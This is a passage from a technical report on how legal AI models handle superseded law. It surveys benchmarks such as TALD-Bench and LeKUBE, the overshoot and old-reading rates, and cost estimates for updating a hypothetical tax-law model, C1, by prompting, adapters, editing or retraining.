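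Fast relearning is most likely after a short or gentle update, which developers would normally prefer. Luo and colleagues found that a pull towards the pretrained weights could preserve the representations of deleted rules even though the model stopped using them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning damaged a model's earlier abilities less than supervised training did at the same level of success on a new task, because it kept the model closer to its starting point. Staying close would protect what C1 knows about other penalties, but it would probably also preserve much of what supported the lawsuit reading. Longer training at a higher rate might remove more of it, with a greater risk of damaging everything else the model has learned.

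None of these experiments reverses a legal reading. Most of them change a broad habit, such as refusing harmful requests or writing in French, while the Second Circuit's ruling changes the correct answer to one question for some taxpayers but not for others. A retrained model could therefore give the new answer, "yes", even where the Tax Court would still answer "no", and these experiments would not detect that failure.

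To measure how much of the lawsuit reading survives in C1, developers would also need a control model from the same base that was never trained on that reading. If both models still answer "no" to 6 percent of the New York questions after the same update, the old reward is probably not the cause. If both answer "yes" to every question, the developers can train copies of each on a few dozen "no" examples and count the training steps until half of the answers switch to "no".

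## How language models handle law that has changed

After an update, C1 could have an old-reading rate of zero and still get many penalty questions wrong. It might now apply the new reading and answer "yes" for taxpayers in circuits that have not ruled, where the old reading still applies.

Handling changed law involves three separate abilities: reporting that the law changed (for instance, that the Second Circuit ruled on section 6038(b) in February 2026), stating the new rule (that the IRS may assess the penalty), and choosing which version applies to a given set of facts. Most studies of language models and legal change test one or two of these, and a good score on one is a poor predictor of scores on the others.

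### Noticing a change

Developers might want a model to read new opinions and report which precedents they displace. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested a simple version of this task. They collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later opinion expressly overrules the earlier decision, then gave five models the full text of each later opinion and asked what it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer 73.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 71.2 percent. GPT-5 answered correctly for 82.5 percent of the overrulings since 1954 but only 35.3 percent of those before 1882, although the early group has just 17 pairs.

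Zhang and colleagues also asked the models whether the opinion had overruled a named case, where the right answer was always "true". GPT-5 got 75.4 percent of these right. Gemini got 42.4 percent, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. When the researchers reversed the question, asking whether an earlier case had overruled a later one, both models correctly answered "false" every time. They conclude that the models rely on simple chronology and do not follow the legal reasoning. GPT-5's perfect score on the reversed question may also partly reflect a tendency to answer "false", which it did 55 times when the answer was "true". Gemini made that mistake only five times, so it does seem to have used the dates.

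These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The test is also easier than the task C1's developers face, because in every opinion it includes, the court states that it is overruling a precedent. An appeals court that adopts a reading for the first time in its circuit may have no precedent of its own to overrule.

A model also needs to distinguish between kinds of legal change, because a ruling usually applies to earlier events and an amendment usually doesn't. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a set of questions on Korean law, gave models a judgment and a description of a later change, and asked whether the cause was a change in social norms, the legal text, precedent, or the facts of society or technology. With reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5 correctly identified 71 percent of the changes in text but only 54 percent of the changes in precedent. Gemini 3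 Flash scored 91 and 45 percent. The gap may not be general, because a small Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, with 18 and 46 percent, and only 26 of the 100 questions concern precedent. If a model misclassifies a reversal as an amendment, it may continue to apply the old reading to earlier events.

### Knowing the new rule

Before 2025, a German tenant who objected to an eviction notice on grounds of hardship had to sign the objection by hand. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used amendments like this one to write 115 questions about events after November 1, 2024. Models trained on earlier text could answer them reliably only if they had another source for the new rule.

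Without such a source, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 percent, but neither gave fully correct reasoning on any question. Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model could be right by luck, and a verifier that checked only the outcome would have rewarded it. The test was slightly unfair to both models because the prompt told them to rely only on the legal texts provided, and this condition provided none. Claude declined to answer 22 times, while ChatGPT never did.

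When a search program supplied the provisions in force on the date in the question, ChatGPT and Claude reached the right outcome on 83 to 87 percent of questions, so they could use the new rule once they had its text. General web search helped less, with ChatGPT right on 47 percent and Claude on 63 percent.

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's prediction of a court's judgment changes when a revision of the statute should change it. It splits legal provisions into parts, such as the person who acts, the act, the conditions and the sentence, and defines 31 types of revision. Courts may not yet have decided any cases under a new text, so there is often no correct judgment to check a prediction against. The researchers instead worked out how each revision should affect the prediction and compared the model's predictions before and after the revision. For example,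 if a revision adds a condition that the facts don't meet, the predicted outcome should change.

Han and colleagues found that the five language models they tested were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it should change. The models adapted well only to changes in the sentence, and every model did better when a change was explicit than when different wording implied it. A model that ignored every revision would pass all the tests that expect no change, so a single overall pass rate could hide this failure.

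### Choosing the version that governs

China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage and other subjects. Courts still apply the older statutes to many earlier events. For example, the older law may govern a dispute decided in 2023 over a guarantee given in 2016. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TALD-Bench, which is built from 51,956 civil judgments that Chinese courts issued between 2022 and 2024, half applying the older statutes and half the Code.

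The model sees the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and has to name the provisions that apply. Its score for a case is

score = (provisions cited in the right version) / (provisions cited by the model, the court or both)

Suppose the court applied two articles of the old Contract Law. If a model cites one of them and the Civil Code's version of the other, it scores 1/2. If it cites the Civil Code's version of both, it scores 0, even though it has found the right legal issues.

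The team tested nine models, each on samples of 100 cases from each half, and repeated this four times. All nine scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. The gap was widest for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.820 and 0.014) and narrowest for GPT-5.4 (0.701 and 0.237). The team also sorted the errors, dividing each case's weight equally among the laws it required. Between 69 and 94 percent of the weighted errors came from applying the Code where an older statute governed, and at most 14 percent came from applying an older statute where the Code governed.

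The benchmark's marking may be a little harsh. China's Supreme People's Court allows judges to use the Code's more specific provisions in their reasoning when the old law still governs the dispute, but the benchmark marks an answer wrong if it cites both versions of the same law. This probably accounts for some of the errors, but it is unlikely to explain a score as low as 0.014.

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The best old-law score in a supplementary test was 0.410, from GPT-5.6 Sol with medium reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.279 and 0.323. Part of this improvement seems to come from a general tendency to choose older law more often. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to medium effort, its old-law score rose from 0.124 to 0.410, but its new-law score fell from 0.788 to 0.682. The gain was larger than the loss, so the model also got better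 at telling when each law applies.

CALRK-Bench has a similar test for Korean law. Each question describes a judgment and a later change in the law, and the model picks the combination of dates for the act and the trial that would lead to the same result. In all seven model settings that Jung and colleagues compared, models did worse when the old rule governed. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was right on 5 percent of those questions and 60 percent of the others. High reasoning effort raised the scores to 49 and 77 percent. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, so with minimal reasoning GPT-5 was systematically picking wrong dates on the old-rule questions.

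The German evidence is less clear. Prior and colleagues wrote another 197 questions that must be answered under an older version of a provision. In one, police order a blood test for a driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge, five months before an amendment allowed them to. In another, an auditor's careless work in March 2020 costs a company 1.2 million euros. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at 1 million euros, and the cap is now 1.5 million.

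On the 113 of these questions that turn on a single provision, ChatGPT-5.2 applied the right version without error 35 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 15 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 12 percent. The models were answering from memory, so some may have chosen the right version but failed to recall its contents. When the search program supplied only provisions in force on the date in the question, the figures rose to between 47 and 73 percent. The program had already selected the version, as a dated encoding would, so the models only had to apply it. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the date filter.

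They call their own evidence for a bias towards recent law "mixed". They compared questions about events before and after October 30, 2014, and found a significant difference only when models used web search. With search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the later events, on a scale from 0 to 1. But superseded law governs the questions in both groups, so the comparison tests whether models handle recently replaced law better than long-replaced law. TALD-Bench compares replaced law with current law, so the two results are compatible.

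### Why knowing both versions is not enough

Models don't seem to fail the old-law cases merely because they don't know the old law. In 50 questions, Huang, Zhou and colleagues showed models the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute. The models scored between 0.88 and 1.00, where guessing would give 0.50. Every model also scored above 0.80 on 16 questions about which law governs under stated conditions. Recognising a text is easier than recalling it, and 16 questions is a small test, but models with this much knowledge should still score far better than 0.25 on the cases.

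The team then added one of two hints to the instructions. The short one reminded the model to consider when events happened and whether the law applies retroactively, without specifying which version to choose. The longer one also summarized the rules, under which new law does not normally govern earlier events unless it better protects the parties' rights or fills a gap in the old law. The table gives scores on old-law cases for models that reason before they answer.

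| Model and setting | No hint | Short hint | Longer hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoner | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| GLM-4.7, thinking | 0.080 | 0.337 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.148 | 0.330 | 0.323 |
| LegalOne-8B, reasoning | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.298 |
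| Claude Opus 4.6, max effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ninth model, rose from 0.135 to 0.474 with the short hint at high effort. Most of the gain came from the reminder alone, so these models could already consider the dates but had not done so. Claude gained much less than the others.

The hints helped models that answer without reasoning first very little. The longer hint raised the old-law score of DeepSeek's chat version only from 0.013 to 0.080. It lowered the score of the instruct version of Qwen3-30B, which had been the best of the whole group without a hint, from 0.292 to 0.164. General ability also predicted old-law scores better with the short hint than without one. Across ten model settings, the rank correlation between old-law scores and scores on a coding benchmark was 0.189 without a hint and 0.697 with the short one, where 1 means that both tests rank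 the models in the same order.

In four models, the team also measured how uncertain the model was at the points in its reasoning where it mentioned a statute or a rule about dates. They used the entropy of the next token,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. H is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two tokens. With the longer hint, the average for Qwen3-30B rose from 0.315 to 0.462 as its score rose from 0.020 to 0.450. This fits the idea that the model normally settles on the Code too early and that the hint makes it reconsider. It is weak evidence for that idea, because a model can be uncertain about its wording without weighing another statute.

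The hint experiments used only old-law cases, so a hint that pushed a model towards older law in every case would also raise these scores. Such a hint would worsen performance on new-law cases, which the experiments did not measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest this is a real possibility. The cause of the preference is unknown. Huang, Zhou and colleagues say that testing whether reinforcement learning contributes to it would require direct experiments on training.

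The preference could also slow retraining with a corrected reward, because a model that picks the older statute only 2 percent of the time would seldom produce a right answer to reinforce.

### What the wrong version costs

In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not claim a lump sum from the Social Security Fund after her sister died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. The law listed the eligible heirs, and siblings were not among them. A 2015 amendment added siblings. A model that applies the current text to her case will produce the opposite answer and cite the correct section number.

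*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on a benchmark of 1,670 items from Thai court decisions. The models received the right section for each case, in either the version in force on the day of the decision or the current one, and their answers were marked from 0 to 10 on the Thai bar examiners' scale. On 428 items where an amendment had changed the rule, using the current text instead of the earlier version lowered the average score by 0.45. On 331 items where only the wording had changed, it made no difference. When the section had since been repealed and the current law contained nothing to cite, the average score fell by 0.79.

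The average loss of 0.45 points out of 10 probably mixes some large losses with many small ones, because an amendment can change a rule without changing the result on particular facts, and the examiners' scale also gives credit for reasoning. The average may therefore seem small even though the same mistake reverses the outcome in the sister's case. The experiment also supplied each model's text, so it measures the effect of using the wrong version, whereas TALD-Bench measures how often models choose it.

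A score based on matching section numbers did not detect the loss. A reward that checks only whether the cited section is genuine or relevant would also miss it, and would give full marks to the answer that the sister can claim.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 50.7 percent of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since been amended or repealed. For Supreme Court decisions, the figure is 67.1 percent. Test sets also go out of date. In the team's earlier benchmark, based on 2024 law, 2.3 percent of the citations to the civil code were outdated two years later.

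The team's audit of 53 legal benchmarks also shows that they rarely grade a model on the version of the law it uses. Answers in 44 of the benchmarks cite statutes, but only nine benchmarks record which version. The team concluded that none grades on version, which is too strong. Among the 53, TALD-Bench gives no credit for a provision in the wrong version, and the German questions have a separate mark for applying the right one.

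### When an update goes too far

These results matter for retraining because an update can overshoot, leading a model to apply the new reading to cases the old one still governs. The old-reading rate can't detect this because it covers only cases where the answer has changed. Developers need a second measure, the *overshoot rate*, which is how often the updated model gives the new answer in cases the old reading still governs.

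Suppose the developers test the updated C1 on 200 questions about New Yorkers and 200 about taxpayers in circuits that have not ruled. It answers "no" to 12 of the New York questions, an old-reading rate of 6 percent, and "yes" to 60 of the others, an overshoot rate of 30 percent. If the developers had run only the New York questions, they would have thought the update had worked.

Amendments carry the same risk for older facts. The invented Act in the earlier table stops the IRS from assessing the penalty for reports due from January 1, 2028. After it passes, the right answer is "no" for a 2028 report but still "yes" for the New Yorker's 2025 report. If the new training questions all concern 2028 and later, "no" is always right, and the reward never corrects a model that also says "no" for 2025. A model that already preferred newer law would be especially likely to make this mistake. Courts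 keep deciding cases under the old law for years after a change. The Chinese courts issued the 25,978 old-law judgments in TALD-Bench between one and almost four years after the Code took effect.

An early benchmark for updating legal models had no test for this. For *LeKUBE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) had law students write 180 invented amendments to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, and tried several ways of teaching them to four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. They judged each update in five ways:

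- *Accuracy*: can the model recite the new text, and name the article when shown the text?
- *Generality*: can it say what changed, and answer a question about a case whose outcome the amendment alters?
- *Locality*: does it still know the articles that did not change?
- *Scalability*: does the update work as well with all the amendments at once as with one chapter at a time?
- *Retainability*: do earlier updates survive later ones?

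Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, taught three of the four models to recite between 77 and 94 percent of the new articles word for word, but it hardly helped them apply the articles. On questions about cases, one model's score went from 42.2 to 44.4 percent, another's from 41.7 to 40.0 and the third's from 37.2 to 40.0. The fourth model failed to learn the texts and no longer answered any case question correctly. Most of the methods that edit selected weights did no better, and one of them, ROME, left three of the four models unable to answer most of the questions. Putting the correct article in the prompt gave every model its best score on the case questions, from 44 to 64 percent.

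The training examples probably explain much of this. Each one asked the model to recite an article by number and gave the text as the answer, so a model could learn the words without using them. Slocum and colleagues later got models to use a planted fact much more widely by training them on thousands of varied documents. The weak results also limit what the last two tests can show. Fine-tuned models kept their scores on criminal law after a further update on civil law, but the first update had added little for them to lose.

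None of the five tests includes a case that arose before the amendment. The case questions always expect the new answer, and the locality questions cover only unamended articles. A model that applied the new text to every case, whatever its date, could therefore get full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only the most basic part of deciding which law applies, and left harder tasks to later work.

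TALD-Bench, CALRK-Bench and the German questions have since supplied such tasks, but they test models as released and don't compare a model before and after an update. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) comes closer. Ovcharov trained small classifiers to predict whether Ukrainian courts would grant a claim in full, in part or not at all, using decisions from 2008–2013, then 2014–2021, then 2022–2026. The general-purpose models improved by 16.5 to 19.0 points on the newest cases and by 1.8 to 6.2 points on the oldest. When he trained them in the reverse order, they lost 12.2 to 14.3 points on the newest cases. Versions pretrained on legal text forgot in both orders.

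This is mildly encouraging for developers who update a model in date order. But the classifiers never had to identify which law applied, and a claim can succeed under both the old law and the new one. They also did worse than a simple method based on word counts, so the pattern may not hold for better models.

### Amended text and changed judicial readings

Nearly all of this evidence concerns statutes whose text a legislature changed. TALD-Bench, LawShift, LeKUBE, the Thai experiment on wrong versions and the German questions all compare one version of a statute with another. C1's problem is different, because section 6038(b) reads the same before and after the Second Circuit's ruling. Prior and colleagues say it remains open how their findings apply in common-law countries, where courts also change the law through precedent.

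A model that prefers newer law gives wrong answers about events that happened before an amendment. After a ruling, the same preference would probably often lead to the right answer, because the newest reading normally governs earlier events too if the case is still open. It would go wrong in closed cases and in circuits that have not ruled. TALD-Bench varies only the date and leaves differences between jurisdictions to future research, so it can't show how often models apply a ruling outside the courts it binds.

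The US study of overruled precedents tests only whether a model recognises that a precedent has been overruled. It doesn't test whether the model can decide a case under the new precedent, or say whether the old one still governs a case that has ended. CALRK-Bench goes further. Of its 100 questions about dates, 48 involve a change in precedent, 44 involve provisions that a court struck down as unconstitutional, and eight involve amendments. Its main results combine all three, which makes them hard to apply to C1. The date of the act usually decides which version of an amended statute applies, but the date of the judgment can matter more after a change in precedent. A model could handle one kind of change well and the other poorly, and still get a middling overall score.

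The Korean questions also describe the change, so the model doesn't need to know about it beforehand. In that respect they resemble TALD-Bench with a hint and differ from most questions C1's users would ask.

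## What it costs to replace a reading

After the Second Circuit ruled on the section 6038(b) penalty in February 2026, anyone who advised New Yorkers about it had to notice the ruling, decide which cases it governed, and correct any program that still gave the old answer. Developers of a model like C1 also have to relabel its training and test cases, retrain it, and check that it still correctly answers legal questions the ruling didn't affect. They may then have to correct answers that people have already relied on.

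### Where the money goes

The table splits a hypothetical budget of $20,000 for one ruling. In this example, staff time costs $140 an hour and the developers need one four-hour training run at $100 an hour, the rate OpenAI charges.

| Part of the work | Staff hours | Cost | Needed without a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the ruling | 5 | $700 | Yes |
| Deciding its scope | 25 | $3,500 | Yes |
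| Changing and testing the encoding | 25 | $3,500 | Yes, if a program applies the rule |
| Relabelling training and test cases | 35 | $4,900 | Only the encoding's test cases |
| Training | 10 | $1,800 | No |
| Checking that unaffected law is intact | 40 | $5,600 | In part, because a code change can also break other rules |
| Total | 140 | $20,000 | |

The hours are guesses, but they suggest that computing is a small part of the cost. The training run costs $400, or 2 percent of the total. The first three parts cost $7,700, which a firm with an encoding but no model would also pay.

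Mistakes about scope are serious because every later stage repeats them. If the lawyer wrongly decides that the ruling applies nationwide, the programmers will encode "yes" for every circuit, and the new labels and test questions will contain the same error. C1 could then pass every test while giving the wrong answer to taxpayers in circuits that have not ruled.

Relabelling can take longer than switching "no" to "yes". OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, recommends training only on tasks where independent experts, given the same information as the model, reach the same answer. Experts would agree about the penalty only if the question stated the date and the taxpayer's circuit, so the developers may have to rewrite old questions that omit them. The guide also warns against tasks that a model can pass by guessing, as it can with any yes-or-no question. Asking C1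 to name the governing decision as well would make guessing harder, but a lawyer would have to write and check longer reference answers.

A developer can start with a small number of examples. OpenAI suggests between several dozen and a few hundred, and Microsoft (2026), which sells a similar service, suggests 10 to 100. Both figures are for trying out the method, not estimates of how many examples it would take to replace a settled reading.

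The budget excludes the cost of correcting earlier answers, which depends on how many there are. By the reasoning in *Rivers*, advice that C1 gave New Yorkers before the ruling is also wrong if their cases are still open. Developers who kept dated logs could find those users and write to them. Such corrections can be the largest cost even when nobody has trained a model, as the millions of debts in Australia's income apportionment dispute suggest.

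### A benefit system that had to change

A British case about ordinary software offers a comparison. Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, depends on the earnings a person receives in each monthly *assessment period*. Employers often pay early when payday falls on a weekend, so a person could receive two salaries in one period and none in the next. Suppose the system ignores the first £300 of monthly earnings and reduces the benefit by 63p for each pound above that. Someone earning £1,000 a month would normally lose £441 of benefit each month, or £882 over two months. If both salaries fell in the same period, the reduction would be 63 percent of £1,700, or £1,071, leaving the claimant £189 worse off over the two months.

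Four working mothers challenged this in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020). The Court of Appeal accepted the government's reading of the regulations, so the software had been applying the text correctly. But the court held that the government had acted irrationally, and therefore unlawfully, by making no exception for people in this position. The government had argued that exceptions would add cost and complexity to a largely automated system. The court did not think this justified leaving the problem unsolved, but it let the government choose the solution.

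Amended regulations took effect on November 16, 2020, 147 days after the judgment. They let officials count one of the two salaries in a different period. The case shows how long a correction can take when no model needs retraining, but the dispute over difficulty does not yield a cost that could be applied to other systems.

### Encoding the rules or reasoning afresh

Developers could avoid changing an encoding by not having one. A model can read the statute for each case and work out the answer, so that after an amendment they would only have to supply the new text. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on 100 invented tax cases governed by nine edited sections of the US tax code. They gave each result a cost:

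- if the calculated tax is too high, the cost is the amount overpaid;
- if it is too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10 percent of the true tax, the cost is 20 percent of the shortfall;
- if the system gives no answer, the cost is $270, the average amount an American spends on filing;
- in all other cases the cost is zero.

The average over the 100 cases is the *break-even price*, the least a company could charge per return if it paid for its system's mistakes.

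| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 works out the tax from the text | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 writes a program for each case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| o3 writes a program for each case | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| o3 uses a hand-written encoding | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| GPT-5 uses a hand-written encoding | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

The best system with an encoding cost $31.65 less per return than the best one without. The encoding helped GPT-5 a great deal but did not lower the cost for o3, an older OpenAI model. The margins of error are wide, at plus or minus $10.34 for the best system with an encoding and $22.16 for the best one without. The systems that used the encoding also received five similar cases with correct translations, so the encoding may not account for all of the savings.

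These prices exclude the cost of writing the encoding. If a legal change required $20,000 of new encoding, a saving of $31.65 per return would recover that cost after 632 returns. A large tax service would reach that number quickly, but a firm with 50 affected clients a year would need more than 12 years, and the law might change again before then. The calculation also counts smaller underpayments as free, so it understates the cost of every system for a taxpayer who later has to pay the shortfall.

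Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only when two separate attempts agreed. With the encoding, this cut GPT-4.1's break-even price from $247.99 to $40.08. The check catches mistakes that differ between attempts, but it would not catch a superseded reading, because both attempts would use the same outdated encoding and agree on the wrong answer.

The cost of writing encodings may be falling. The IRS's free filing service, Direct File, took $16 million and more than two years to build, according to *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own system has a language model write a separate function for each box on a tax form, following the official instructions. It runs the functions on tax returns whose correct values are known, then has the model rewrite any function that gives a wrong value. On separate test returns for 2025, GPT-6's program was right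 95 percent of the time before repairs and 100 percent after. When GPT-6 worked out the returns with web search but no program, it got 66 percent right. The tests with and without a program seem to have used slightly different numbers of returns, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap.

This makes amendments much easier to encode once the IRS has updated its forms. The deduction for state and local taxes, for example, had a flat cap of $10,000 for most people in 2024. For 2025 the cap is $40,000, reduced by 30 percent of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. With an income of $550,000, the cap is $25,000. A programmer has to replace a number with a formula, which the new form's instructions already give.

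A court ruling comes without a form or a set of correctly completed returns, so a lawyer would still have to decide what it means and work out test cases. Tests can also miss errors. The returns used for repairs in the 2024 version reached 94.6 percent of the boxes but only 44 percent of the branches, the different paths a program can take depending on its conditions. Han, Takashima and colleagues then compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions. They proved 43 equivalent and found six mistakes by Claude and one in the reference code. The reference code's mistake gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. A verifier with such a mistake would reward the model for it thousands of times.

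### What training costs in 2026

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices training for o4-mini, a small reasoning model, at $100 an hour. OpenAI charges for time spent producing answers, grading them, updating the weights and running validation, but not for queues, preparation or safety checks. In the guide's example, a job takes six hours and the customer pays for four, or $400. If another OpenAI model does the grading, the customer also pays for that model's tokens. A verifier that runs an encoding avoids the token charge, though a slow program would lengthen the run.

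Few developers can still buy this service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says that in May 2026 the company closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and that it will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. On October 23, 2026, it will shut down o4-mini, the only model the reinforcement service supports, along with its fine-tuned versions. A developer who trained a legal model on o4-mini in January will therefore have to replace it, even if the law has not changed.

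Microsoft was still expanding its own reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini in April 2026, when it offered training from 13 regions. It also sets its own retirement dates, and says it will retire fine-tuned GPT-4o on March 31, 2027.

Open-weight models reduce this dependence because developers can keep a copy of the starting model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $80 an hour to train two of them, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, according to the price list in its *Amazon Bedrock*. It charges for the entire training workflow, so if OpenAI's six-hour example took the same time at AWS, the bill could be $480 despite the lower rate. Storing each trained model costs $1.95 a month, so keeping C1 for a year to reproduce its old answers would cost $23.40. In March 2026, another Amazon service, SageMaker, added reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 more open-weight models, including one with 72 billion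 parameters, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), a post on a cloud vendor's blog, lists a training price of $0.44 per million tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. If C1 were that size and produced eight 1,000-token answers to each of 1,000 questions, training on the answers would cost $3.52. Tinker charges separately for reading the questions and generating the answers, but the total would probably be far less than the price of an hour of a lawyer's time.

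### Five ways to change the answer

Developers can put the new reading in the prompt, swap an adapter, edit the weights, continue training C1, or restart from a checkpoint that predates the old reading. In every case, someone must first notice the ruling and decide its scope. The table compares the options from that point on. The delays are estimates that assume the developers already have test questions.

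| Response | Cost beyond deciding the scope | Likely delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the reading in the prompt | Cents or dollars a day for extra text | Hours | The model ignores the text, or a search fails to find it |
| Swap an adapter | Very little if a suitable one exists, otherwise a training run | Minutes, or days to weeks | The old reading is in the base model, or other lessons go with the old adapter |
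| Edit the weights | Little computing, but extensive testing | Hours to days | The model states the new rule but does not apply it |
| Continue training | A training run, new labels and full checks | Days to weeks | The new answer never earns a reward, or the model overshoots |
| Restart from an earlier checkpoint | All later training and checks again | Weeks or more | The old reading came from an even earlier stage |

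Putting the new reading in the prompt is the cheapest of the five options at this scale. Adding an entire court opinion of 15,000 tokens to each of 200 questions a day would add 3 million tokens, which would cost $16.50 a day, or about $6,000 a year, at AWS's price for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the service can reuse its processing of the opinion, the price per token falls by 90 percent. A 500-token summary would cost $0.55 a day even without that discount. The larger uncertainty is how reliably a model follows a reading in its prompt when training has rewarded a different one.

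Adapters save memory because they leave the original weights alone. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method that Tinker uses according to SiliconANGLE (2025), a layer with a weight matrix W instead uses

W + BA

where training changes only the two narrow matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A contain 65,536 between them. When Edward Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), they reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and a saved adapter took up 35 megabytes where a full copy of the model took 350 gigabytes. Training was only about 25 percent faster, so the method saves much more on hardware and storage than on time.

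These savings help most if the developers planned for the change. If they had trained the lawsuit reading into its own adapter, they could remove it on the day of the ruling without affecting C1's training on housing law. A single adapter for all of tax law would be simpler to run, but removing it would also discard the rest of the tax training. Removing either adapter also restores the base model's answer, which may still be "no".

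Editing a model's weights takes few examples, but developers can do it only if they have the weights, which rules out closed models such as o4-mini. Editing methods also did poorly with both planted facts and the invented amendments in *LeKUBE*. Developers would have to test the edited model so thoroughly that editing might save little compared with training.

Continued training costs about $400 in computing at OpenAI's example price. Paying for more hours won't help if C1 never gives the new answer, a limit that OpenAI also warns about. Developers can check for this before the full run with a short trial costing a few dollars, since they only need to sample answers and count how many are "yes".

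A restart becomes more expensive the longer the developers wait. If C1 has had seven training runs since the older checkpoint, repeating them at $400 each costs $2,800. Repeating the checks after each run, at $5,600 per round in the invented budget, would cost another $39,200. Checking only the final model would save most of this, but would make it harder to tell which run had caused a problem. A restart makes most sense soon after the old reading entered training, or when the provider is about to retire the model.

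Developers can also combine these responses by using the prompt immediately while they prepare and test a new adapter. They would pay for two sets of checks, but fewer users would receive the old answer in the meantime.

### A worked estimate of updates and wrong answers

The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers comes from a real legal service. Six superseding events occur in a year, each update costs $20,000, and 30 days pass before it is ready. Users ask 200 affected questions a day. Until the update, the model gives the superseded answer to 90 percent of them, and each wrong answer costs somebody $50 on average. The yearly costs are

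updates = 6 × $20,000 = $120,000

wrong answers = 6 × 30 × 200 × 0.9 × $50 = $1,620,000

The $50 would be the average loss per wrong answer if one in 200 led to a loss of $10,000, the standard section 6038(b) penalty for one year, and the others did no harm.

Under these assumptions, the wrong answers cost 13.5 times as much as the updates. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows where the two costs become equal.

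| Assumption | Starting value | Value at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an update | $20,000 | $270,000 |
| Delay | 30 days | 2.2 days |
| Affected questions a day | 200 | 14.8 |
| Old-reading rate before the update | 0.9 | 0.067 |
| Loss per wrong answer | $50 | $3.70 |
| Events a year | 6 | None, because both costs rise together |

Updates cost more than wrong answers if an update costs more than $270,000, or if one of the next four values falls below its threshold. Several smaller changes together can have the same effect. With a delay of 10 days, 50 questions a day and a loss of $10, wrong answers cost $4,500 per event, and the updates cost more than four times as much. Many narrow provisions probably fit this case. A firm that gets two questions a week about a rule would do better to put the new reading in the prompt and wait to retrain until it has other reasons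 to.

Where the starting assumptions hold, updating the model quickly matters more than training it cheaply. Each day of delay costs $9,000, about as much as halving the price of an update would save. If the delay lasted 147 days, as in the Universal Credit case, wrong answers after a single ruling would cost $1.32 million.

Developers could reduce this loss by adding the ruling to the prompt while training continues. If they added it after two days and the old-reading rate fell from 0.9 to 0.1 for the other 28, the loss per event would be $18,000 plus $28,000, or $46,000 instead of $270,000. They could also stop answering affected questions and refer users to a professional. That would save money if a referral cost less than $45, the expected loss from an answer with a 90 percent chance of being wrong.

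A poor update can cost more than a late one. If C1 keeps an old-reading rate of 6 percent after training, 12 answers a day remain wrong, which costs $600 a day, or $201,000 over the other 335 days of the year, for one ruling. If users also ask 100 questions a day about circuits that have not ruled, an overshoot rate of 30 percent would add $1,500 a day, or $502,500 over the same period. On these numbers, skipping the $5,600 of checks would be a mistake.

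The developer pays for the updates, while users bear most of the loss from wrong answers unless a contract or a court shifts it. Jurayj and colleagues assumed that the company pays for its system's mistakes. A company that does not would have much less financial reason to update the model quickly, although the total loss would be the same.

### How often the law changes

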